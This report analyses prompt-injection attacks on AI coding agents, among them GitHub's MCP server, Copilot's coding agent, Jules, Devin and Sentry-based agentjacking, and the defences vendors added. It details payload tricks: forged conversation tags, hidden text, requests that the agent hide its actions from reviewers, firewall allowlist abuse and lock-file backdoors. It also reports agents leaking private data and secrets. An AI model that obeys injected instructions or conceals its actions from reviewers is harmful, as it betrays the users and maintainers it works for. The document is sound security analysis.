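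The most severe of the three, rated 9.9, was in the AI Gateway, the service that connects GitLab to AI models. *GitLab Patches 9.9-Rated AI Gateway Flaw Allowing Command Execution* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that logged-in users could escape a sandbox and run commands on customers' self-hosted systems.

These flaws are more dangerous than a leaked issue title, but they don't show whether a hidden comment could still make Duo recommend a malicious package. GitLab doesn't rule this out, and warns in its current Duo documentation that its guardrails "do not eliminate all vulnerabilities".

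## An agent connected through MCP that published private data in a pull request

An agent that can write to a public repository can publish private data there itself, as Duo's reviews did, so the attacker doesn't need an image or a link. Invariant Labs, a Zurich security company, demonstrated such an attack on GitHub's own MCP server in May 2025 and described it in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025).

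### What the server lets an agent do

In April, GitHub (2025) released its MCP server, a rewrite of one by Anthropic, which created the protocol and makes the Claude models. An agent connected to the server can search code, read and write issues, create branches, commit files and open pull requests. Documentation from 12 June (GitHub, 2025), about two weeks after Invariant's report, also lists a tool for merging pull requests. All the tools were on by default.

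The server works on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explained, so what it can reach depends on the user's access token. GitHub offers two kinds of personal token, classic and fine-grained. A classic token that allows work on private code covers every repository the user can access, public or private. With a fine-grained token, the user can choose individual repositories.

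A developer with several projects may create one broad token because it is easier than creating a separate one for each. Access to private code was also part of the server's appeal. GitHub's launch announcement used a request to show the user's private repositories as its example prompt.

### The attack on a Pac-Man game

Invariant set up a GitHub account with a simple Pac-Man game in a public repository. The account also had several private repositories containing personal projects and sensitive information about the user.

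1. The attacker opened an issue complaining that the game's author deserved more recognition. It asked for a section about the author in the game's README, based on the READMEs of all the author's repositories, and a list of the author's other projects. It also claimed that the author didn't care about privacy.
2. The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues. The model was running in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, with the GitHub MCP server connected.
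3. Claude went through the list of issues, found the attacker's request and followed it.
4. Claude used the user's token to read the private repositories.
5. Claude added what it had found to the game's README and proposed the change in a pull request on the public repository.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary, and the user's plan to move to South America. The information never reached the official README, as heise online noted, but anyone could read it in the pull request. The agent committed private information but no malicious code, and it did not change the game itself.

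The payload was in plain view, unlike those in most of the attacks on chat assistants. A maintainer who read the issue would probably have found it odd. But people ask an agent to look through their issues partly to avoid reading them all, and this user never specifically mentioned the malicious one.

Invariant called its own injection relatively simplistic and reported that many off-the-shelf detectors missed it. The company didn't name the detectors or say how often the attack worked. Claude 4 Opus was very new at the time but is now several generations old, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how a current model would respond.

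### What the attack needed

The attack depended on a token with broad access. If the user's token had covered only the game's repository, Claude could still have followed the issue's instructions, but GitHub would have refused its requests for the private repositories.

The user also had to ask about the issues, because the attacker had no way to start the agent. A general request was enough.

Finally, the user had to allow the tool calls. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant wrote, without giving figures, that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* pointed out that confirmation protects users only if they check the details every time, which becomes tiring when an agent makes many calls.

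An attentive user could have stopped this attack when Claude asked to read a private repository during a task about a public game, or when it asked to publish text that included the user's salary. However, both requests came among other GitHub calls that the task did need.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison called the combination that made this attack possible a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. He had worried that people would create it by connecting several MCP servers to one agent, but GitHub's server had all three parts by itself.

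### Could the same route deliver malicious code?

Invariant didn't test whether this attack could make an agent write malicious code, but most of the steps would be the same. The attacker would post an issue asking for a harmful code change instead of a biography. The user would make the same request, and the agent would commit the change and open a pull request. The agent wouldn't need to read any private repositories, so a token with write access to only the game's repository would be enough.

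The attacker would have to make the change look like an ordinary feature or fix, since a model may refuse an obvious request for a backdoor. Unlike the leak, harmful code in a pull request doesn't affect the project until someone merges it, so a reviewer could still reject it.

How much review helps depends on the project's settings. The agent uses the user's token, so its pull request comes from the user's account, and a reviewer may trust it more than one from a stranger. In June 2025 the server gave agents the merge tool by default, and its tools for committing files accept the name of any branch. An agent with a maintainer's token could therefore try to merge its own pull request or commit directly to the default branch. Projects can prevent this on GitHub by requiring another person's approval, but a project with one maintainer may have nobody else to ask.

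In September, GitHub (2025) announced a tool that lets an MCP agent give coding tasks to Copilot's cloud agent. An outside attacker can't start the cloud agent directly, but an MCP agent they have taken over might be able to, using a maintainer's token and a task description the attacker wrote. This would require the user to have turned on the MCP server's Copilot tools, which are off by default.

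### One repository per session

Invariant argued that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by changing the server alone, because the server's code had no flaw. The user had permission to make every call in the attack. If the user had wanted a biography in the README, the server would have received the same requests to read private files and open a public pull request, so it couldn't detect that an attacker had prompted them.

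Invariant therefore proposed that a separate program monitor the agent's calls and let it access only one repository per session. DevClass noted that Invariant was promoting its own product, Guardrails, for this purpose. The company thus had a commercial interest in a solution outside GitHub's server, but its argument about the server is sound.

The program blocks any call whose repository or owner differs from those in earlier calls. In the Pac-Man attack, Claude's first call listed the issues in the game's repository, which the program would have allowed. Its first attempt to read a file from a private repository would have named a different repository, so the program would have blocked it. Claude could still have opened the pull request, but it would not have contained the salary or the travel plans.

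The names of the private repositories might still have leaked. GitHub's search tools don't require a repository name, so the rule may have nothing to compare. A search of the user's repositories can return the names of private ones, and those names were part of the leak. A complete policy would have to restrict search separately.

The rule also hinders some legitimate work. A developer might want an agent to change a library and then update an application that uses it. If the two are in different repositories, the agent would need two sessions, and the second would start without what the agent learned in the first.

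The rule keeps private data from crossing into a public project, but it would not stop an agent from making a harmful change to that project's code. Suppose a stranger's issue on the game asks for a new feature that contains a backdoor. The agent reads the issue, edits the code and opens a pull request on the game. Every call names the same repository, so the program would not block any of them.

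A token limited to one repository has much the same strengths and weaknesses, and it needs no extra program. In the server's documentation, GitHub (2026) recommends separate tokens for different projects. Invariant considered token permissions too rigid.

MCP dropped sessions in July 2026, which makes it even less likely that the server could enforce Invariant's rule. GitHub (2026) removed the session storage from its server. A server that handles each request separately has no record of which repository the agent used before, so the user's software, or a program between it and the server, has to keep track of that.

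### What GitHub changed in the server

GitHub has added several safeguards to the server since its release. The last two columns of this table are inferences from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Date | On by default? | Effect on the Pac-Man leak | Effect on a harmful change to the same public project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | By June 2025 | No | Prevents the pull request | Prevents it |
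| Secret scanning | August 2025 | Yes | None, since the data wasn't a password or key | None |
| Fewer default tools | October 2025 | Yes | None | None |
| Hidden-text filter | December 2025 | Yes | None, since the payload was visible | Helps only if the payload is hidden |
| Lockdown mode | December 2025 | No | Probably prevents it | Probably prevents it |
| Labels on data, enforced by the user's software | By May 2026 | No | Prevents it | None under the policy for public data |

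No default safeguard would have stopped Invariant's attack. The optional ones would help, but users have to know about them and accept their drawbacks.

Read-only mode removes the tools that change anything on GitHub. An agent in this mode could still read the malicious issue and the private repositories, but it couldn't use this server to publish what it found. It also couldn't propose a bug fix. Since December 2025, users have been able to choose individual tools instead, for example to let an agent comment on issues but not commit files.

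In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the agent's tool calls in public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens. The server blocks a call that contains a secret unless the user chooses to continue. GitHub acknowledged that this doesn't stop leaks of other data, which would include a salary or a plan to move abroad.

In October, GitHub (2025) reduced the default tools to five groups, which still include the repository, issue and pull request tools that the attack used. In January, GitHub (2026) made the server hide tools that a classic token doesn't have permission to use, but the token still gives access to the same repositories.

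Lockdown mode, which withholds text written by people without write access, is the strongest evidence against Invariant's claim that changes to the server couldn't solve the problem. When DevClass covered the attack, someone had already proposed a similar filter on the server's issue page, and DevClass called the idea interesting but crude.

Lockdown mode might not have stopped the Pac-Man attack. GitHub's documentation names seven operations that the mode affects, each of which reads a single issue or pull request. Listing a repository's issues isn't one of them, and Claude found the payload by going through that list. But GitHub also describes the mode more broadly, as limiting everything the server shows from public repositories, so the documented set of operations may be incomplete.

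Aikido reported that in versions up to 1.0.2, the mode could also misjudge who had write access, which might let a stranger's text through. The flaw on servers shared by several users affected versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026).

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes an August test of Lockdown mode on a repository where the tester wasn't a collaborator. The server returned an error even for an issue whose author should have had write access. The tester guessed that the token lacked permission to check other people's access. If so, Lockdown mode is useful to maintainers working on their own projects, as in Invariant's attack, but not to developers reading other people's projects.

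### Labels that follow the data

About a year after Invariant's report, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* presented a more precise defence against the same attack. Microsoft worked with GitHub to have the server label its results as public or private, and as trusted or untrusted. The user's software tracks these labels as the agent works. If the agent has read both untrusted text and private data, a policy stops it from posting anything in public.

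In the Pac-Man attack, the policy would treat the stranger's issue as untrusted and the user's other repositories as private, so it would block the last step, the pull request. The policy is more flexible than Invariant's rule because an agent can still work across several public repositories, or several private ones.

But the policy has the same gap as Invariant's rule. An agent that reads a stranger's issue and changes the same public project never touches private data, so it can finish the task without asking anyone. Microsoft also describes a stricter policy, under which untrusted data can never influence an important action. That should prevent harmful changes, but it would also prevent an agent from fixing a bug that a stranger reported, at least without a person's approval.

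GitHub's server only supplies the labels, and a separate service enforces them, according to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for the labelling code. This supports a narrower version of Invariant's claim: the server can block the attack by withholding strangers' text or the tools for writing, but a defence that keeps both also depends on the user's software. Copilot CLI's support for enforcement is experimental and doesn't yet cover all the server's tools.

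### A fake error report that ran code

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes "agentjacking", a similar but more damaging attack through another connected service, Sentry, which collects error reports from websites and applications. Many websites include a public Sentry key in their code so that visitors' browsers can send these reports, and an attacker can use the same key to send a fake one. Tenet's fake report included a false solution formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran a software package that the attacker had chosen.

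The package ran on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions and could reach GitHub tokens and other credentials. Requiring review of pull requests wouldn't have prevented this, because the code ran before anyone proposed a change. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when Tenet had told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys.

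Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June and published it six days later. Sentry added a content filter, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. A broader fix remains difficult because Sentry, like GitHub's issues, has to accept text from outsiders to work.

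## A feature request that made Copilot add a backdoor

Invariant's attack published private data but didn't change the game's code. Three months later, Trail of Bits used an issue to make GitHub's Copilot coding agent add a backdoor to a web application. The maintainer only had to give the agent a reasonable feature request and accept the result.

### From an issue to a pull request

A maintainer starts the agent by assigning an issue to Copilot. According to GitHub, the maintainer can also choose which branch Copilot starts from.

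According to GitHub's walk-through for new users, Copilot then reacts to the issue with an eyes emoji, opens a branch and a pull request, and turns the issue into a checklist. It ticks off the tasks as it commits code, runs the project's tests and then asks for a review. If the reviewer wants changes, Copilot revises the code and asks again.

GitHub assumes in this walk-through that the maintainer writes the issue, and tells maintainers that writing it is the step where they will be most involved. But on a public project, a stranger may have written the issue. GitHub also suggests assigning several issues at once, which presumably leaves maintainers less time to think about each one.

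According to Microsoft, the person who requests the work can't approve Copilot's pull request. A second person therefore has to review the change if the project requires an approval, but otherwise one maintainer can assign the issue and merge the result alone.

### The request for Spanish and French

Trail of Bits attacked a small web application of its own, which helps visitors choose a security vendor. The attack went as follows:

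1. The attacker opened an issue that praised the application and asked for Spanish and French versions. Text hidden among image tags contained further requests.
2. The maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot.
3. Copilot installed a genuine translation package. As part of the same command, it downloaded the attacker's script and ran it.
4. The script changed an address in the project's lock file, a generated file that records the exact version and download address of each package the project uses. A legitimate package would now come from a copy that the attacker had altered.
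5. Copilot opened a pull request with the translation feature and the altered lock file.

After a maintainer merged this and deployed the new version, the application would run any command the attacker put in a particular part of a web request. The researchers demonstrated this on a local copy of the application by sending a request that made it return the list of user accounts on its computer.

Copilot wrote the translation feature and ran one command, but it didn't write the backdoor. The harmful code was in a package stored elsewhere. The researchers left the model as little work as possible because a model that has to write a backdoor itself may refuse or make a mistake.

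### Why Copilot followed the hidden text

The researchers first filed an issue asking Copilot to write down the text it had received and explain how it recognised the parts of a conversation. The answer showed that GitHub puts an issue's title and description between tags in a longer prompt. Copilot could not tell GitHub's tags from tags an attacker had typed.

The payload therefore included a fake earlier conversation in which the user added requirements to the task and Copilot agreed to them. Trail of Bits included the agreement to make Copilot less likely to refuse, since it would seem to have accepted the requirements already.

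The researchers first tried the attack with a harmless request. They hid a forged conversation in an issue, asked Copilot Chat about the issue, and then asked it for a list of security vendors. Copilot named Trail of Bits ten times, following the request in the hidden text.

In the real attack, the payload described the script as a security measure that the user ran on every project. It also included a request to keep the script secret, supposedly because malicious people were watching the agent's notes and the measure would fail if they learned about it. Without this explanation, the request might have looked suspicious. The attack needed secrecy because Copilot's plans and summaries are among the first things a reviewer reads.

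Trail of Bits did not report testing these tricks separately, so it isn't clear which of them the attack needed. In GitHub's 2025 tests in VS Code, models often ignored a bare malicious instruction, which suggests that at least some of the tricks mattered.

GitHub says each of Copilot's commits links to a log of the session, so the attack was probably not completely hidden. The payload could influence how Copilot described its command, but the command itself was presumably still in the log. A maintainer who opened the installation step there might have noticed that it also downloaded a script.

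### How the script got through the firewall

A firewall limits which internet addresses Copilot can reach. GitHub presents it mainly as a defence against data leaks. The firewall always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to interact with GitHub. By default it also allows a recommended list of other hosts, such as package registries, so that Copilot can download what a project needs. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

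Trail of Bits found the list of allowed hosts in the log of a Copilot run. One of those hosts serves individual files from GitHub repositories, including strangers' repositories. The researchers put their script in a repository and gave Copilot its address. The firewall allowed the download, so the maintainer would not have received a warning.

A few weeks earlier, GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) had announced settings that let projects add hosts to the firewall's allowlist, drop the recommended list or turn the firewall off. Dropping the list probably wouldn't have stopped this attack, because Copilot would still have needed to reach GitHub. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) later announced that organisations could control these settings for all their repositories, but custom rules can only add hosts to the list.

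Other vendors have had similar trouble with shared hosts. In June 2025, Rehberger told OpenAI that the list of allowed sites for its Codex agent included domains where an attacker could set up resources. OpenAI closed the report as not applicable the same day, according to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*. Cursor, which makes a code editor and cloud agents, warns users not to allow a whole region of Amazon's storage service when the agent needs only one address there, because an agent under an attacker's control could then send data to any storage area in that region.

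GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past its firewall, and that the firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or a project's own setup steps. The Trail of Bits attack worked without any of these gaps. A firewall that has to let an agent fetch code from a public host can't easily distinguish useful scripts from harmful ones.

### One changed address in a lock file

A Python project usually lists the packages it needs by name. A tool such as uv, which Trail of Bits used, works out which versions are compatible and which other packages they depend on, then writes the result to a lock file. Everyone who installs the project from that file gets the same packages. The lock file normally includes a checksum for each download, which is a short code calculated from the download's contents.

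In this invented example, both entries are for the same version of the same package:

| Field | Harmless entry | Altered entry |
|---|---|---|
| Package | colour-names | colour-names |
| Version | 2.1.0 | 2.1.0 |
| Download address | packages.example/colour-names-2.1.0.whl | downloads.example/colour-names-2.1.0.whl |
| Checksum | 7c1e04… | e94b7a… |

The altered lock file entry makes the installer fetch a different file. The entry's checksum protects against someone swapping the file after the project has recorded a genuine checksum, but an attacker who can edit the lock file can replace the checksum too.

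Trail of Bits chose the lock file because it believed programmers rarely review changes to these files and even more rarely read each address. The company gave no figures, but this is plausible because a tool generates the file, and one new package can add many lines of addresses and checksums. The visible request for translation support also gave a reviewer reason to expect a new package and a changed lock file.

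A project could catch this change in several ways:

- **Check the addresses.** A short program can reject any lock file with a download address outside the registries that the project normally uses. This would catch the invented example, but not a malicious package on an approved registry.
- **Compare the checksums.** The registry publishes a checksum for each file. If the lock file has a different one for the same file, something is wrong.
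- **Generate the file again.** A maintainer can discard the agent's lock file and create a new one from the list of packages, on a machine that the agent hasn't used. Newer versions may cause some harmless differences.

The project's ordinary tests would probably pass, because the altered package can do everything the original does. GitHub's current scans might also miss the backdoor. Copilot's cloud agent now checks new code for vulnerabilities and secrets, and packages for known vulnerabilities, but in this attack the harmful code was outside the repository, under the name of a legitimate package.

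### How strong the evidence is

The demonstration shows that the attack could work from start to finish. Trail of Bits published the issue and Copilot's pull request, so readers could inspect both. But the company didn't report how many attempts it made or how often Copilot followed the issue's instructions.

An attacker wouldn't necessarily need a high success rate, because they could test the payload on their own repository, as Trail of Bits did, and use it on somebody else's project once it worked. A failed attempt on a real project could still expose the attacker, for instance if Copilot mentioned the hidden request in its pull request.

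The evidence that a human reviewer would miss the backdoor is weaker. The researchers played both attacker and maintainer, and they didn't test the changed address on an unsuspecting reviewer. They invited readers to look at the pull request and see if they would have caught the change, but those readers already knew that it contained a backdoor.

A real attack also needs maintainers who use Copilot, want the feature, assign it to the agent, merge the pull request and deploy the new version. The demonstration used a small application, which made this easier. A larger project may have several reviewers, automatic checks on its packages, or a developer who would rather do the translation differently.

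The attacker must get a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot, which is a small obstacle if the request is useful. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* lists this assignment as the only prerequisite for another attack on the same agent, which worked by changing an issue.

### Whether GitHub closed the hiding place

Trail of Bits didn't mention a response from GitHub or say whether it had reported the attack before publishing. GitHub may have since blocked the image tags without announcing it, but nobody seems to have published a retest.

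Under its bug bounty rules, GitHub probably wouldn't treat most of this attack as a security flaw. According to an undated GitHub page, a report earns nothing if it shows only that an issue can influence what the agent does in its own repository, or that the agent proposed insecure code. The researcher has to show, for example, that a change reached a protected branch without the required review, but in the Trail of Bits attack a person accepted the change.

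The script is harder to classify. GitHub accepts reports that the agent reached a network resource outside its assigned repository, and Copilot fetched the script from another repository. But the firewall allowed that host by design, so GitHub could reasonably call this normal behaviour.

### Similar attacks on other agents

Rehberger published attacks on several coding agents in August 2025. The one most like the Copilot attack targeted Jules, Google's cloud agent. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes an issue whose visible text was a request to add a comment to the program's main function. The same issue contained instructions in invisible Unicode characters to add an extra function, then compile and test the code.

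Rehberger asked Jules to look at the issue. It made a plan and, without anyone approving it, added the function and ran the program. The function was a harmless stand-in for a backdoor that only printed a message. Rehberger also found that Jules did not always follow invisible text.

On 15 August he tried a new feature that let users assign an issue to Jules by adding a label. Jules copied the issue's text, including the invisible characters. The hidden request appeared in Jules' proposed plan, so a careful user could have caught it. The Copilot payload had asked the agent to leave out such traces.

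Rehberger told Google in February 2024 that its Gemini models followed instructions in invisible text, and he reported the problem in Jules in May 2025. As far as he could tell, Google had not fixed it when he published.

Rehberger's attacks on Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, did more damage to the agent's own machine. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, an issue mentioned a support tool that could help with debugging and linked to Rehberger's website. Devin followed the link and downloaded a malicious program. When the program didn't run, Devin changed the file's permissions and tried again, which gave Rehberger remote control of the machine.

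In early attempts, Devin soon stopped the program. Rehberger then made his server send commands as soon as the program connected, and estimated that an attacker could steal secrets within a few milliseconds. He found the attack more reliable when the issue sent Devin to a website, though Devin sometimes followed complex instructions in the issue itself.

A second attack needed no malicious program. Rehberger asked Devin to investigate the latest issue, which seemed to be about an error. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* explains that Devin had unrestricted internet access by default. Devin made several mistakes while building a request to an outside server, then corrected them and sent the user's stored secrets there. In another test, it pasted access tokens for Slack and Jira, two workplace services, into a stranger's website.

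Copilot's firewall would probably have blocked both outside servers, so it offers some protection that Devin lacked. Rehberger reported the attacks to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged them within days but did not answer his questions about a fix in the following four months.

A team at IBM Research found similar problems in a commercial assistant that resolves GitHub issues. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which took place in 2025, but doesn't name the product. A repository's owner started the assistant by tagging an issue. One group of agents found the relevant code and suggested a fix, and a second group could write the change and open a pull request.

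The attacker needed only permission to open an issue. The researchers hid instructions in a link with no visible text and wrote false error reports. When an error report didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. It could then change its own copy of the code to match the false error and base its proposed fix on that copy. The paper doesn't give a success rate or show that any project merged a harmful change.

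An attacker could use the same kind of issue to take over the computer that ran the assistant. The developers had limited the assistant to a list of approved commands, but some of those could start other programs. From that computer, the researchers could access copies of other customers' repositories, so one maintainer tagging an issue could put unrelated projects at risk.

The assistant's developers told Eykholt and colleagues that users who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The researchers rejected this, because a maintainer can't consent to instructions that the page doesn't show.

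## Rewriting an issue after the maintainer has assigned it

Three months before the Trail of Bits attack, the security researcher Adnan Khan attacked the same agent, Copilot, with an issue that was harmless when the maintainer read it. Khan rewrote the issue just after the maintainer assigned it to Copilot. GitHub released the agent as a public preview on 19 May (GitHub, 2025), and Khan reported the flaw two days later. The Trail of Bits issue contained its hidden text from the start, so a maintainer could have found it by opening the issue's editor.

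### A gap of about three seconds

Security researchers call this kind of flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which a program uses something without making sure that it hasn't changed since someone checked it. Here the maintainer checked the issue by reading it, but Copilot worked from whatever text the issue contained when the agent started.

François Proulx (2025), in *Split-Second Side Doors*, estimated the gap between the assignment and Copilot's reading at about three seconds. Proulx works at the security company Boost Security and found the flaw independently of Khan. With his estimate, the attack runs like this:

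| When | What happens | Text on the issue's page |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | The maintainer reads a reasonable feature request | Harmless |
| 0 seconds | The maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot | Harmless |
| Within about 3 seconds | The attacker edits the issue to add a payload | Malicious |
| At about 3 seconds | Copilot reads the issue | Malicious |
| Seconds later | The attacker restores the old text and deletes the revision from the issue's history | Harmless |
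| Once Copilot has committed the code | The attacker opens a pull request that sets off the code | Harmless |

A script that watches the issue can easily detect the assignment and edit the issue within three seconds, which is very little time for a person. The maintainer would have to reload the page during those few seconds to see the payload.

Khan could have put the payload in the issue from the beginning, since most maintainers wouldn't have noticed it. He used the race because it made the attack more serious. Even a maintainer who fetched the raw text through GitHub's API would have found nothing wrong when assigning the issue.

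### From an edited issue to the project's secrets

In the visible text of the edited issue, Khan requested a document about human-friendly software development. He put the payload in a link's query string, the part of the URL after the question mark. He also found that Copilot followed instructions in an image's alt text, which GitHub has since blocked.

The payload was a request for a workflow that would automatically check incoming pull requests with a linter, a tool that looks for mistakes and untidy code. The linter came from an account that stood in for the attacker's, and the workflow would give it one of the project's secrets, supposedly a token the linter needed. Secrets are the passwords and keys that a project stores for its workflows, for example to publish new versions of its software.

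Khan needed a workflow because the agent can't read these secrets itself. According to GitHub, Copilot receives only the secrets that a project has added to the agent's environment. But Copilot can write workflow files, and a workflow can use the project's other secrets when it runs.

Copilot added the linter to its plan and committed the workflow to a new branch in the project's repository. The attacker then only had to open a pull request from a fork, targeting Copilot's branch instead of the default branch. This started the workflow at once, without any action by the maintainer.

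The workflow downloaded and ran the linter. Khan's example of a malicious linter searched the machine's memory for secrets and then reported that the code had passed. The workflow passed only one secret by name, but it loaded all of them to find that one, so the attacker could take them all. The attacker also got a token with full write access to the repository.

Nobody had merged Copilot's pull request at this point. A reviewer could still find the strange workflow in it, because restoring the issue's text didn't remove the workflow, but rejecting the pull request wouldn't recover the stolen secrets. In the Trail of Bits attack, by contrast, a careful review could have prevented the harm.

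Khan didn't publish a success rate. GitHub accepted his report, which he describes as high-severity, and paid him a bounty on 31 July 2025. GitHub doesn't pay bounties for prompt injection alone, but this attack also bypassed an approval that GitHub was supposed to enforce.

### Why GitHub trusted Copilot's branch

Anyone can put any code in a fork, but only people with write access can create a branch in the project's own repository, so GitHub treats a branch there as the work of someone the owner trusts. Workflows on these branches can use secrets and get a token that can write, while workflows that run for a fork normally get no secrets and a read-only token.

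Projects sometimes need to do more with a stranger's pull request than a read-only token allows, such as labeling it. GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger makes this possible by running a workflow with the project's permissions and secrets, even if the pull request comes from a fork. In May 2025, GitHub took the workflow file from the pull request's target branch. Outsiders could choose that branch, but they weren't supposed to be able to change its contents.

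Copilot had permission to create branches in the repository, and it wrote code to them based on a stranger's text. GitHub then treated the workflow as if a maintainer had written it.

PortSwigger's *GitHub awards bug bounty hunter $25,000 for Actions secrets theft report* describes a similar failure in 2021, when Teddy Katz got untrusted code past the same trigger. He made a pull request target a single commit instead of a branch. Since GitHub shares commits between a project and its forks, he could target a commit he had written himself that contained a malicious workflow. Khan compares the result to that of his own attack, which additionally needed a project with Copilot turned on and a maintainer willing to assign the issue.

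GitHub had been more careful with Dependabot, its older bot for updating packages. Workflows that Dependabot triggers get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, because an update may bring in malicious code. Copilot's branches had no such limits, and Khan explains that GitHub relied only on a manual approval.

When GitHub launched the agent, it promised that workflows "won't run without your approval". If Copilot started a run, for instance by pushing a commit, someone with write access had to approve it. But when an outsider opened a pull request against Copilot's branch, GitHub didn't ask for approval because the outsider had started the run, even though Copilot had written the workflow.

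### The same race in NVIDIA's copying bot

An attack on a bot with no language model led Proulx to the Copilot flaw. NVIDIA uses this bot, called copy-pr-bot, to test outsiders' code. In early 2025, a maintainer who thought a pull request looked safe would post a short approval comment. The bot then copied the code from the outsider's fork to a branch in NVIDIA's repository, where the tests could run.

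An attacker could wait for the comment and push a new commit before the bot made its copy. The bot checked that the commenter was a maintainer, but not whether the code had changed since the maintainer saw it. It also had permission to add workflow files, which GitHub's standard workflow token can't do. The attacker could add a malicious workflow to the repository, then put the harmless code back in the fork. Proulx confirmed the attack in a test environment with a tool that Khan had written for such race conditions.

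In both attacks, a trusted bot moved an outsider's material across the boundary between fork and repository. The NVIDIA attack was more reliable in one respect, because the bot copied the attacker's file exactly, while the Copilot attacker could only describe the workflow and hope that the model would write it correctly. But the Copilot attacker only needed a maintainer to assign a feature request, not to review and approve code.

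Proulx reported the Copilot flaw on 3 June 2025, and GitHub marked the report as a duplicate the next day. By then, according to Khan, GitHub had stopped outsiders from triggering workflows on Copilot's branches. Proulx doesn't say whether he used the attack to reach the secrets, so his report is better evidence for the race than for the rest of the attack.

### What GitHub fixed, and when

GitHub closed the attack at two points in 2025 and then changed the trigger for everyone.

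| Date | Change | Effect on Khan's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 22 or 23 May 2025 | Pull requests targeting a Copilot branch no longer start `pull_request_target` workflows | The attacker can't run the workflow |
| July 2025 | GitHub closes the race | The attacker can't change the task after the assignment |
| 8 December 2025 | GitHub takes `pull_request_target` workflows only from the default branch | The workflow can't run on this trigger unless somebody merges it |

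Khan dates the first fix to 22 May in his explanation of the attack and to 23 May in the timeline at the end of his post. Either way, GitHub stopped the theft of secrets within two days of his report.

The race condition stayed open longer, until July according to Khan, who doesn't give the day. Until then, an attacker could presumably still change an issue's text and have Copilot write malicious code, but the resulting pull request would have had to pass review. Proulx asked GitHub about the flaw on 10 November, and GitHub confirmed within an hour that it was fixed but didn't say when.

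GitHub hasn't explained how it fixed the race condition. It says in its documentation that Copilot won't see comments added after the assignment, but doesn't mention later edits to the description, which Khan used.

The December change was broader. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) gives a reason unrelated to Copilot: projects would fix a vulnerable workflow on their default branch but forget about old copies on other branches, which attackers could still trigger. The change also blocks the last step of Khan's attack for every bot that creates branches. This matters for Copilot's competitors because, according to Khan, GitHub didn't let their agents block workflow runs the way Copilot could.

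In June, GitHub (2026) added a further protection to checkout, the standard step that downloads a project's code for a workflow. The new version blocks common attempts to download a stranger's unreviewed code while the workflow has access to secrets. This probably wouldn't have stopped Khan's attack by itself. His workflow downloaded the stranger's code, but the linter stole the secrets. An attacker who controls the workflow can also choose an older version of checkout.

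In March 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could turn off the manual approval and let workflows run as soon as Copilot pushes code (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*). The approval is still on by default, and GitHub warns that workflows may have access to secrets. Turning it off speeds up testing, but if a hidden payload then gets Copilot to write a workflow that runs on every push, the attacker may not need to trigger that workflow.

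Khan had expected developers to get tired of approving Copilot's runs and to write programs that approved them automatically. The maintainer's first look at the issue would then be the only check left.

### Khan's second report

Khan sent GitHub a second report about the same general behaviour, apparently on 22 May 2025, when his timeline lists an "additional vector". He withheld the details because GitHub hadn't fixed the flaw. He asked for news on 17 October, and GitHub replied that it would check with its engineers. On 2 December he tested the flaw again and could still exploit it.

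His timeline ends with that test. In July 2026, his post still said he couldn't disclose the flaw and would update the page after a fix. Neither he nor GitHub seems to have announced a fix since.

The December trigger change took effect six days after Khan's last test, so it could have closed the second flaw too. But Khan mentions the change in his post and still says he can't disclose the second report, which suggests that the change didn't close the flaw, or at least that he had no confirmation that it did.

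The second flaw may also be less serious than the first. Khan wrote that the first counted as high severity because the victim only had to assign an issue, so the second may require the victim to do more. He also wrote that attackers could no longer change an issue, trick Copilot and run a workflow without approval. If that is right, the second flaw must work in some other way.

### Approving one fixed version

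The general remedy for these races is to make an approval apply to one exact version. This is easy for code because Git, the system GitHub uses to store projects, identifies each commit by a hash, a code calculated from its contents and history. If an attacker changes anything, the new commit has a different hash, and an approval that names the old hash doesn't cover it.

NVIDIA adopted this remedy by May 2025. NVIDIA says a maintainer's approval comment must now include the commit's hash unless verified NVIDIA contributors have signed all the commits. Red Hat found the same race in OpenShift Pipelines, its tool for building and testing software, and set the same requirement for a fix. In the tool's planned strict mode, an approval without a hash would not start anything.

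Comparing times is a weaker alternative. Jupyter Notebook's developers tried to prevent such a race by checking whether anyone had pushed code after the maintainer's comment. In the summer of 2025, Proulx discovered that their script looked for the time of the last push in the wrong place, found nothing and skipped the check. The researcher who reported the original race had approved this fix. Proulx recommends that any such check stop the process if it gets an unexpected value.

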